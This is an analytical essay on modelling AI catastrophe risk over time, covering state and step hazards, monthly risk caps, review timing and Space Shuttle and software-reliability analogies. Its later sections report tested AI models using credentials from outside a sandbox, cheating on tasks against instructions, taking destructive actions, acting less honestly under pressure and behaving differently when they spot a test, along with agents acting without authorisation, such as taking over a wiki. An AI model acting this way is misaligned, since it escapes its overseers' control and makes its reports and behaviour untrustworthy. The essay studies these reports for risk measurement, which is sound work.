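Hours of human work are also an incomplete measure of exposure. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 hours of human work a month, either as 1,000 one-hour tasks or as 25 forty-hour tasks, and failure is rare in both cases. With a constant hazard, the expected number of failures is the same. If the hazard falls during each task with a shape of 0.6, the short tasks produce about four times as many failures as the long ones. If it rises with a shape of 2, the long tasks produce 40 times as many as the short ones. Moving from short tasks to long ones could therefore sharply lower or raise the company's monthly failure rate, even with the same model and the same total work.

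## Risk per month and risk per release

Replacing an AI model may change a company's monthly risk far more than giving the same model different work. A piecewise-constant hazard model allows a new rate after the switch but adds no risk for the switch itself. It may therefore leave out much of the danger, because developers learn how a new AI model behaves partly by building and using it.

### State hazard and step hazard

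State hazard is risk that builds up for as long as a system of a given capability exists or runs. Step hazard is risk that comes from moving to a more capable system, however long the move takes. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, similarly separates risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress.

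In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares AI development to a climbing expedition, where each day spent high on the mountain and each stretch climbed is dangerous. A model already in use carries state hazard, because it has more chances to act against its developer's intentions the longer it runs. Training a stronger model with unknown properties carries step hazard.

To combine the two, let H be the cumulative state hazard over a period, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances that each release in the period causes a catastrophe through the change itself. The survival probability is

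e^(−H) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose a developer's systems have a state hazard of 0.1 percent per month. The developer releases new models at the end of February and the end of August, each with a step risk of 1 percent. H for the year is 0.012, so the survival probability is e^(−0.012) × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96.8 percent. The risk for the year is 3.2 percent, and more than 60 percent of it comes from the two releases. A forecaster who spread the total evenly over the year would understate the risk in the first and third quarters, when the releases happen, and overstate it in the other two.

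| Quarter | Releases | Risk | Forecast from the yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| April to June | 0 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| July to September | 1 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| October to December | 0 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The average gives the correct risk for the year as a whole, but not for any single quarter. It is more than two and a half times the true value in quarters without a release, and almost 40 percent below it in quarters with one. Breakpoints should therefore be placed at deployments rather than at the ends of calendar quarters.

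A release may also change the monthly rate that follows it. If the state hazard rose to 0.15 percent per month after February and to 0.2 percent after August, the risk for the year would be 3.8 percent.

### What counts as a step

Releases vary greatly in size. Gan measures step hazard per unit of capability gained, so the total risk doesn't depend on how many releases a developer divides the gain into. Twenty small updates with a risk of 0.1 percent each carry almost the same total risk as two large releases at 1 percent each. A forecaster who assigned 1 percent to each of the twenty updates would get a total of 18 percent. Other risks, such as someone forgetting to switch on a safeguard, do depend on the number of releases.

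The number of releases also has to be forecast. In the example, the year's risk would be 1.2 percent with no releases, 5.1 percent with four and 7.0 percent with six. The risk depends mainly on the expected number of releases. If the number followed a Poisson distribution with an average of two, instead of being exactly two, the year's risk would change by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

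Even the expected number of new models is hard to predict. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would pass the EU's training-compute threshold by the end of 2028. If each new model carried the same step risk, that range alone would make the cumulative step hazard uncertain by a factor of three.

Release plans can also change suddenly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A forecaster who had expected a December release would have had to move or delete that step in the forecast.

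Internal deployments matter too. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had developed two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Its staff were already using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering. A forecast with breakpoints only at public releases would have missed this internal deployment.

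The date to use depends on the kind of catastrophe. A model could sabotage its developer's research as soon as staff start using it, or even during training. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon usually has to wait for public access, unless someone steals the model first. A new model can therefore need one breakpoint for internal use and another for release, each with its own step risk.

Slowing development lowers the risk per year but can raise the total risk of reaching a given level of capability. If the developer in the example spread the same two releases over two years instead of one, the total risk would rise from 3.2 to 4.3 percent, because the step hazard would be the same but the state hazard would last twice as long. Two years at the original pace, with four releases, would carry a risk of 6.2 percent. To also lower the total risk of reaching a given level of capability, developers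 have to use the extra time to make their models safer.

### When most of the risk comes late

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published a worked example of a very dangerous transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, the transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

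Gan converted the example into monthly hazards. In this version, capability grows slowly at first and then rapidly, because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. Progress becomes 28 times faster over the 18 months, and the hazard per unit of progress rises ninefold. The monthly hazard therefore grows about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes from the last three months.

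A 75 percent risk over 18 months corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If the hazard is spread evenly, it is 0.077 per month, or 0.924 in the first year, which gives a 60 percent chance of catastrophe by month 12. Suppose instead that one constant rate applies for the first 15 months, which carry a quarter of the total hazard, and another applies for the last three. The first year's hazard is then 12/15 of that quarter, or 0.277, which gives a 24 percent chance of catastrophe by month 12, compared with about 15 percent under Gan's full curve.

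| Assumption | First 12 months | Months 13 to 15 | Last 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate | 60% | 21% | 21% |
| Two constant rates | 24% | 7% | 65% |
| Gan's curve | 15% | 17% | 65% |

These are period probabilities, and every row gives a total of 75 percent. One well-placed breakpoint corrects most of the error for the first year and nearly all of it for the last three months, but it greatly understates the risk in months 13 to 15 compared with Gan's curve.

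The choice also affects what a forecaster should conclude from a year without a catastrophe. Under the single constant rate, surviving the first 12 months would leave a 37 percent risk for the remaining six, about half the original 75 percent. On Gan's curve, the risk would fall only to 71 percent, because most of it comes in those last six months.

All of these inputs are subjective judgments. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain and gives its figures only "for the sake of example". Gan assumed the share of hazard that falls late rather than deriving it from data. Other forecasters are far less pessimistic about the total risk. Gan cites Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

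If the total risk over the 18 months were 25 percent, with the same timing, the first-year risk would be 17 percent with one constant rate, 6 percent with two constant rates and 3 percent on Gan's curve. A lower total therefore doesn't remove the error from averaging, which would disappear only if the hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months.

### A cap of 1 percent per month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the American government to slow AI development. One was a cap on each company's risk, such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

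The figure comes from a rough calculation. The project assumes that a good system of risk limits could cut the risk of takeover during the transition from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month.

But the project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the regulator used that year, the same 40 percent would be spread over 30 months, and the monthly average would have to be 0.57 percent. The project notes that the maximum for any one month would be higher, since the early months would probably be less dangerous.

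A company that incurred exactly 1 percent every month would have a 0.99^12 chance of getting through a year, or 88.6 percent.

| Period | One company | Three companies, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

If the companies' risks came entirely from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all used, the yearly risk from three companies would be 11 percent, the same as from one. The project itself calls the limit of one percent per month "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours. One percent per month is about 14,000 in a billion per hour, and the outcome would be much worse.

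Another problem with a monthly cap is that it limits how fast a company can take on step risk, but not the total. Suppose a new model would carry a 3 percent step risk. The cap would forbid the company from introducing it in any month, however long it waited, unless it made the model safer in the meantime. But if the company could divide the same advance into four releases of 0.75 percent in four consecutive months, it could stay within the cap and still take on almost 3 percent in total.

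The risk is also hard to measure from a company's record alone. By the rule of three, showing that it was below a limit of 1 percent per month would take 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe. A company at five times that limit would still have a 54 percent chance of going a year without one.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants independent assessors with employee-level access to forecast each company's risk for a stated future period. The government would use a weighted average of their forecasts. The project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to call their AI systems safe, and that it would be hard to prove an assessor's judgment was biased. Existing assessments, including one by METR, give no numerical estimates of risk.

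Assessors could disagree enough to make the cap either irrelevant or prohibitive. Even with rapid progress, the 2026 expert panel's medians imply a risk of about 0.02 percent per month until 2030 for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If assessors thought the existential risk was no higher than this, the cap would never stop anyone. On Gan's curve, by contrast, the combined hazard of three companies passes 3 percent per month before the end of the first year and is forty times that by the end of the curve.

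In August the project said risk limits were its best guess at the ideal system but would be difficult to run well. By late 2026 it preferred a rule that was easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which the project published on 18 November, proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the disclosures. Regulators or the companies would then limit the share used to make AI more capable.

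Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent a takeover. An auditor can use computer logs to check compliance with the limit, but the hazard would still be uncertain.

### Combining a ceiling with a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline, meaning a limit on how late any level of capability arrives. The hazard in the model is

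[h + k × v] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, and knowledge gained from one model also lowers the hazards of later ones. During a pause v is zero, so only the state hazard remains. In Gan's scenario, the two hazards are equal at full speed, so the total hazard doubles when development resumes.

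The ceiling is 0.0492 per month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline allows 12 months of delay. Whether the companies can meet both the ceiling and the deadline depends on how quickly safety research makes models safer, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a speed from the AI Futures Project's estimate that risk limits could reduce the total risk from 75 to 40 percent.

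To do this, Gan treats the limits as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level. The first models are fairly safe, so the pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. To bring the total to 0.511, a 40 percent risk, the year's research must reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which means each month of research must cut the later hazard by 8.3 percent.

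Gan uses this productivity to work out the shortest time in which a company could meet the ceiling.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
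4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of delay.

The 17.2 months fit within 30 months, but no policy could keep both promises if the productivity of safety research were below 0.57 times the inferred value. The actual threshold is higher, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

Gan proposes that the company put all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follow its original development path one year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the same capability research then takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety.

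| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk at the inferred productivity | Value of customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no limits | Not applicable | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual share for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

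The second column gives productivity as a multiple of the inferred value, so the third policy fails to meet the ceiling if that value is correct. The first learning policy succeeds even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as inferred, in which case the risk is 8 percent. However, customers receive no service until month 30. Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the inferred value.

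Most of the reduction in risk comes from the safety research, since the ceiling alone guarantees little. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77.2 percent, slightly higher than the 75 percent risk of developing AI at full speed without rules. A limit on the cumulative hazard would bound the total directly, but companies would still need time to produce the safety knowledge.

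In this model, slowing down increases the total risk if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous AI model would exist for longer. Requiring companies to do their research with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late in the transition, when the state hazard is highest.

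A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the company would pass through the more dangerous stages faster afterwards. A pause that started after month 12.8 would raise the risk. These results assume that step hazard depends only on how far capability advances. If a faster advance were more dangerous per step, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

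In other 2026 papers, Gan uses the same scenario to study where the computing power for safety comes from and how rivals respond. Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving computing power from customers to safety early in the transition could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any level of capability. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy would cut it to 14 percent.

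In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competition explains much of the speed of the transition. Three racing companies complete it in 18 months with a 75 percent risk, while a rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Each company gains from being early but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company slows down on its own, its rivals only partly follow, so most of the benefit is lost.

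In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's if the country behind keeps racing. The ceiling delays the leader mainly in the late, dangerous stage, which gives the other country time to reach the same stage. Adding up the monthly risks of a single company or country would miss this effect.

The weakest practical assumption, which Gan acknowledges, is that a regulator can observe the hazard. No instrument measures a hazard of 0.0492 per month, though auditors can count chips and tell training from serving customers. They would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

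### Setting review dates

A constant failure rate should be assumed only for a limited period. Regulators can end that period after a fixed time or when a new model arrives, or use both limits. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, used both. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every three months, whichever came sooner, even in the middle of training.

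Anthropic now also publishes periodic assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on the dates it covers, unreleased models, and the review before internal deployment, so Anthropic checks each new model in addition to reporting periodically.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also ties safety reports to both releases and the calendar. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, and must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The first deadline depends on the market release, which may come months after staff start using the model internally.

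In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed earlier dates for risk assessments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) makes these assessments one of five principles for legislation. Companies would have to complete one before they start training each new frontier model and another before they start using it internally.

Gan's scenario shows how a purely calendar-based review could fail. Suppose assessors measure the hazard perfectly every three months. At month 12 it is 0.035 per month, below the ceiling of 0.0492. It passes the ceiling at month 13.1, and by the next review, at month 15, it is 0.103, about twice the ceiling. If the assessors assume that rate will hold, they will forecast a 27 percent risk for the last three months, when the true risk is 65 percent. Even at month 17, with one month left, a forecast based on the current rate would be 31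 percent, when the true risk is 48 percent.

A review after every tenth of the total rise in capability would track the danger better. The assessors would make five reviews in the first 15 months and five in the last three. But they would need a reliable measure of capability, and a company would have to pause at each review until they finished, because capability might otherwise rise by another tenth before they reported.

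Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days. Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, but wants longer waits. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period would also separate two breakpoints in a forecast that otherwise come close together: the end of training and the model's first use in AI research.

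Calendar reviews are still needed because the state hazard can change without a new model. Attackers may find a way around a safeguard, or a company may give an existing model access to more sensitive systems. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the danger that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. A serious incident should therefore also trigger a review.

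Readers interpret words such as "low" too differently for such words to show whether a company stayed within a 1 percent cap. The standards behind the reports also change. Anthropic's safety policy had three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the August report describes new thresholds for automating AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Someone comparing two reports has to separate changes in the danger from changes in the standards before adjusting the rate.

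## How failure rates changed at redesigns, fixes and new releases

Reviewing a failure rate at each release makes sense if rates change mostly at releases and stay fairly steady in between. AI models have too short a history to show whether they do, but some older technologies have long ones. NASA flew the Space Shuttle for 30 years, changed its design many times and lost two vehicles with their crews. Near the end of the program, NASA estimated how dangerous each version had been.

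### The Space Shuttle's steps

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, started from NASA's latest risk model, which combines the probabilities of many possible accidents, to calculate the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at important points in the programme. Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps instead of falling a little with every flight as engineers often expect. It barely improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers, and fell substantially only after disasters such as Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. At times it rose because of outside events or because managers gave up safety margin for performance.

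Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes estimates from the newspaper *Florida Today* of the risk of disaster on space shuttle flights: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites Hamlin's paper for a lower risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight. The first four flights had ejection seats, which NASA later disabled, so the risk may have risen during the first nine.

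The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 − (8/9)^9 × (9/10)^16, or about 94 percent.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the sizes of the largest changes in the Space Shuttle's risk. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. Between the two, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, following a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent.

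Together, these three changes would have left the risk at 70 percent of its starting level, or about 1 in 14. The final risk was 1 in 90, about a sixth of that. Smaller changes must therefore account for much of the improvement, though some of them may also have been responses to the accidents.

The step shape comes partly from Hamlin's method. The study calculated the risk only for flights that NASA chose because of historical events or major redesigns, so it could hardly have shown a gradual change between them. The two losses alone are far too few to show how the hazard changed over time.

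### What the flights themselves could show

Before Challenger, people made very different estimates of the Shuttle's risk. The table compares them with the retrospective ones.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
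| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| Hamlin's retrospective study | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

NASA lost one vehicle in those 25 flights, on the last of them. The probability of 24 successful flights followed by a loss is 0.7 percent under Hamlin's rates, 0.8 percent under the engineers' rate and 1.4 percent under Weatherwax's. All three are small because the first loss could have come on any flight, so only their relative sizes matter. The flights give no reason to prefer 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, but they are strong evidence against the managers' figure, under which this record is about 700 times less likely than under Hamlin's rates.

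The 1 in 10 estimate therefore depends on what engineers learned from the accidents. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge from the model by replacing the early risks of debris strikes and booster failure with present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The estimated risk just before the 25th flight then fell about fivefold, to roughly 1 in 50. They take this as the figure a detailed assessment would have produced at the time.

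Hindsight can make the estimates too high or too low. Investigators study the causes that destroyed a vehicle, and may overrate them if the accident was partly bad luck. The model may still understate a danger that was just as great in 1985 but never caused an accident. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding call the retrospective estimates "actual" risk and conclude that earlier studies were too optimistic. The managers were certainly too optimistic, but the "actual" values also come from a model.

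Three years before Challenger, Weatherwax used more historical data than the 1982 study and estimated the risk at 1 in 35, which was much better than the managers' estimate. Nobody could have known the exact risk, and John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told *Florida Today* that there was "no way to know at the time", but this better estimate was available.

An average over the whole programme can also seem reassuring. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a 1 in 85 risk of loss per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They considered this consistent with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But they estimated the risk for the Shuttle as it was in 2009, and most of the flights in the record used earlier versions.

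At a constant risk of 1 in 85 per flight, the expected number of losses in 129 flights is 1.5. Hamlin's later figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights alone, and about 3.8 in all 129 even if every later flight carried only the final risk of 1 in 90. With 3.8 expected losses, the chance of two or fewer is still about 27 percent. The record is therefore compatible with both a constant rate and one that fell ninefold.

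### Smooth curves that hide steps

Unmanned rockets have failed often enough for engineers to count the failures directly. Benjamin and colleagues report 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999. For nineteen launch systems, about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted smooth curves to several rocket families and to the Shuttle estimates, and found that the risk of loss halved about every 40 flights. Their Shuttle curve starts at 13 percent and falls to 1 in 84 by the 133rd flight, close to Hamlin's 1 in 90. Over the first 25 flights, the curve gives 2.6 expected losses, the same as Hamlin's steps, but the risk falls by more than a third on the curve and by only a tenth in Hamlin's figures.

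Describing the fall in failure rates as a curve is compatible with describing it as a series of steps. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the curves fall because engineers remove each hidden danger once a failure reveals it. Each removal lowers the failure rate by a step, and many small steps look like a curve. Either description would work for forecasting the total risk of a long programme, but the risk of the next flight depends on what engineers have just changed.

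Failure rates can also step up after a design change. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) attributes some failures of the Centaur, an American upper-stage rocket, to design changes that improved it or adapted it to new launch vehicles. The improvement curve for the Centaur family was an average of separate curves, one for each configuration. A forecaster who extended the family's curve could therefore underestimate the risk of a new configuration.

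When there are only a few failures, a constant failure rate can appear to have dropped. Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years. The observed rate therefore fell from one accident per 2,000 reactor-years to one per 11,000, but with a constant rate, at least two of the three accidents would happen that early about 18 percent of the time.

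### A software model with a step at every fix

In 1972 Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda proposed one of the first models of software reliability, in which the hazard is constant between failures and drops by the same amount at each fix. Suppose a program starts with N faults and each contributes a hazard φ. Before the i-th failure, programmers have fixed i − 1 faults, so the hazard is

λᵢ = φ × (N − i + 1).

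With ten faults that each contribute 1 percent per day, the hazard starts at 10 percent per day and the first failure takes ten days on average. After nine fixes the hazard is 1 percent per day, and the last failure takes another hundred days on average. After the tenth fix the program has no faults left.

The model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, independently of the others. It also assumes that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without adding a new one, and that people keep using the program in the same way. A new kind of use could expose faults that rarely caused failures before.

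One can test the model on the record of 130 failures in a command and control program that Littlewood and Strigini published. Fitted to the first 70 failures, the model implies that the program began with about 91 faults and had 21 left after them. The table compares the model's forecast for the rest of the record with what happened. It also includes Moranda's later variant, in which each fix lowers the hazard by the same proportion (about 2 percent for this program) instead of the same amount.

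| Running time after the 70th failure | Failures recorded | Forecast, equal amounts | Forecast, equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25,829 units | 30 | 19 | 38 |
| Next 32,349 units | 30 | 2 | 25 |

The original model predicts that almost no faults remain by the end, yet the program was still failing nearly once per 1,000 units of time. The most likely explanation is that some faults caused more failures than others, and early fixes removed the worst ones. The resulting rapid progress led the model to underestimate how many faults remained. The variant does much better here because it allows later fixes to reduce the failure rate by less.

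The Shuttle's software did not meet the assumption of perfect repair. Orr, who worked on the software, describes a fault introduced by the changes made since the first flight. It affected the timing of commands that separate the boosters and the fuel tank, and Orr puts the probability of the error at 1 in 6. Engineers found the fault in the summer of 1984 and delayed a launch by two days to fix it.

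Another potentially fatal fault had been in the same program since before the first flight, but nobody noticed it until March 1986. It could matter only after a rare combination of events, whose probability Orr puts at less than 1 in 240, so the two faults posed very different risks. When Challenger was lost, the software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. Most of them posed little danger, which is another reason a count of faults is a poor measure of the hazard.

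Later models relaxed the assumptions. In 1973 Bev Littlewood and John Verrall treated the failure rate after each fix as random, so a fix could make a program worse. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto made the starting number of faults random and had the failure rate decline smoothly instead of in steps. Other models gave each fix only a certain probability of success, which is more realistic but adds another number to estimate from the same few failures.

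None of these models describes the release of a new AI model well. They describe one program as programmers repair it, whereas training a new AI model can change all the weights at once. How much weight to give the old model's failure record then depends on what the developer believes about the two AI models.

### From one Claude model to the next

Test results for Anthropic's Claude models have changed by much larger factors than the Shuttle's risk did at any one redesign. One test placed the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

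An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also scored much better than its predecessors. The other results in this table come from *Section 4a* and *Overview*, two sets of notes on Anthropic's report about that model.

| Behaviour in tests | Earlier model | Later model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used resources from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | 13-fold |
| Cheated on computer-use tasks, despite instructions against it | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% | 8-fold |
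| Took destructive actions | Two generations earlier: 25% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% | 31-fold |

A forecaster who kept using the old rate after any of these releases would have been wrong by a factor of eight or more. But not every change was an improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk (the danger from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. One release can therefore lower the rate of one kind of failure and raise the rate of another.

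Risk ratings in words can change even when the model doesn't. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its report on Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Someone who tracked only the summary would have recorded an improvement.

The percentages in the table are failures per test, which don't convert directly into failures per month. Testers choose scenarios likely to cause trouble, which ordinary users may rarely create. The models may also behave differently when they identify a scenario as a possible test. Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the 13-fold reduction may therefore disappear outside the tests.

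A lower failure rate also doesn't guarantee a lower catastrophe rate. *Overview* describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If failures become ten times rarer but each is ten times as likely to lead to a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate stays the same.

### Why incident counts are not rates

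Incidents outside such tests might seem to give a better estimate. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents acted in ways that nobody had authorised or wanted. Most of them happened in May or June, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports. The latest was on 6 October. The dates suggest that the hazard jumped in late spring and then fell, but the published count depends on more than the hazard:

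published incidents = hazard × exposure × share detected × share disclosed.

If agents do twice as much work in a month and the company detects three times as large a share of incidents, the count of detected incidents rises sixfold without any change in the hazard. Several of these quantities were changing at OpenAI during 2026.

Turning the counts into rates would require the number of agent runs in each month, which Bouke's audit also found missing from many safety evaluations. Customer use would be the wrong measure of exposure, because some of the incidents occurred while OpenAI was still training or testing a model. OpenAI later cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, which removed some opportunities for such incidents.

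**Detection.** All four cases that OpenAI added in October happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. It has since extended monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Wider monitoring can reveal more incidents even as agents become safer.

**Disclosure.** OpenAI set up its public list only after a serious incident in July. In September it adopted the voluntary process introduced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that cases ready for disclosure should appear within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer.

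Outsiders sometimes force a disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers an episode that began on 24 May. Independent researchers published a report on it on 4 September. The next day, 104 days after the episode began, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

Such delays can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that four incidents happen every month and each takes three months on average to come to light, with a constant hazard of discovery. By mid-October the company would know of about 3.2 of the four from May, 2.5 of those from July and only 1.1 of those from September, so the rate would appear to have fallen by about two thirds between May and September.

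The delay does not explain why so few of the cases date from before May, since those have had the longest time to surface. OpenAI may have searched its records from May and June more thoroughly, or the models it was training then may have misbehaved more. The published dates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Both the dates and the totals depend on what counts as one incident. Forlini puts the earliest case in January, while Fried and Sabin put it in the previous October. One of the reports covers events in both months, which may explain the difference. Another report covers 27 pieces of altered text, and the wiki episode involved roughly 17,000 posts. Counting reports, affected files or posts would give very different totals.

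Incident counts can also rank models in the opposite order from test results. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent misbehaviour, includes 13 incidents from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, 7 from its report on Opus 4.7 and 1 from its report on Opus 4.6. By that count, Mythos Preview looks 13 times worse than Opus 4.6, although it cheated only about an eighth as often in the computer-use test. The catalogue took these 21 incidents from published documents and counted only those described in enough detail, so a company that reports more openly will appear to have a more dangerous model.

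### How long a jump can stay hidden

Suppose a company detects and discloses every incident immediately, and a new release triples the rate from one incident a year to three. The chance that the next quarter passes without an incident is e^(−0.75), or 47 percent, compared with 78 percent at the old rate. Someone who thought at the time of the release that a tripling was as likely as no change should still give the tripling a 38 percent chance after a quarter without incidents, and a 12 percent chance after a year without any.

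The company also couldn't conclude from one incident in the first quarter that the rate had risen, because there is a 22 percent chance of at least one incident at the old rate. To avoid frequent false alarms, it has to wait for several incidents. The table shows the results of three possible rules.

| Time since release | Incidents needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is unchanged | Chance of an alarm if the rate has tripled |
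|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 2 years | 5 | 5% | 71% |
| 3 years | 7 | 3% | 79% |

Developers now replace their models well within a year, so a company would usually release another model, and perhaps change the failure rate again, before it could detect the first jump.

Slow discovery makes this worse. At the tripled rate, the company has a 47 percent chance of knowing of no incident from the new model at the end of the first quarter if it discovers incidents immediately. That chance rises to 76 percent if discovery takes three months on average.

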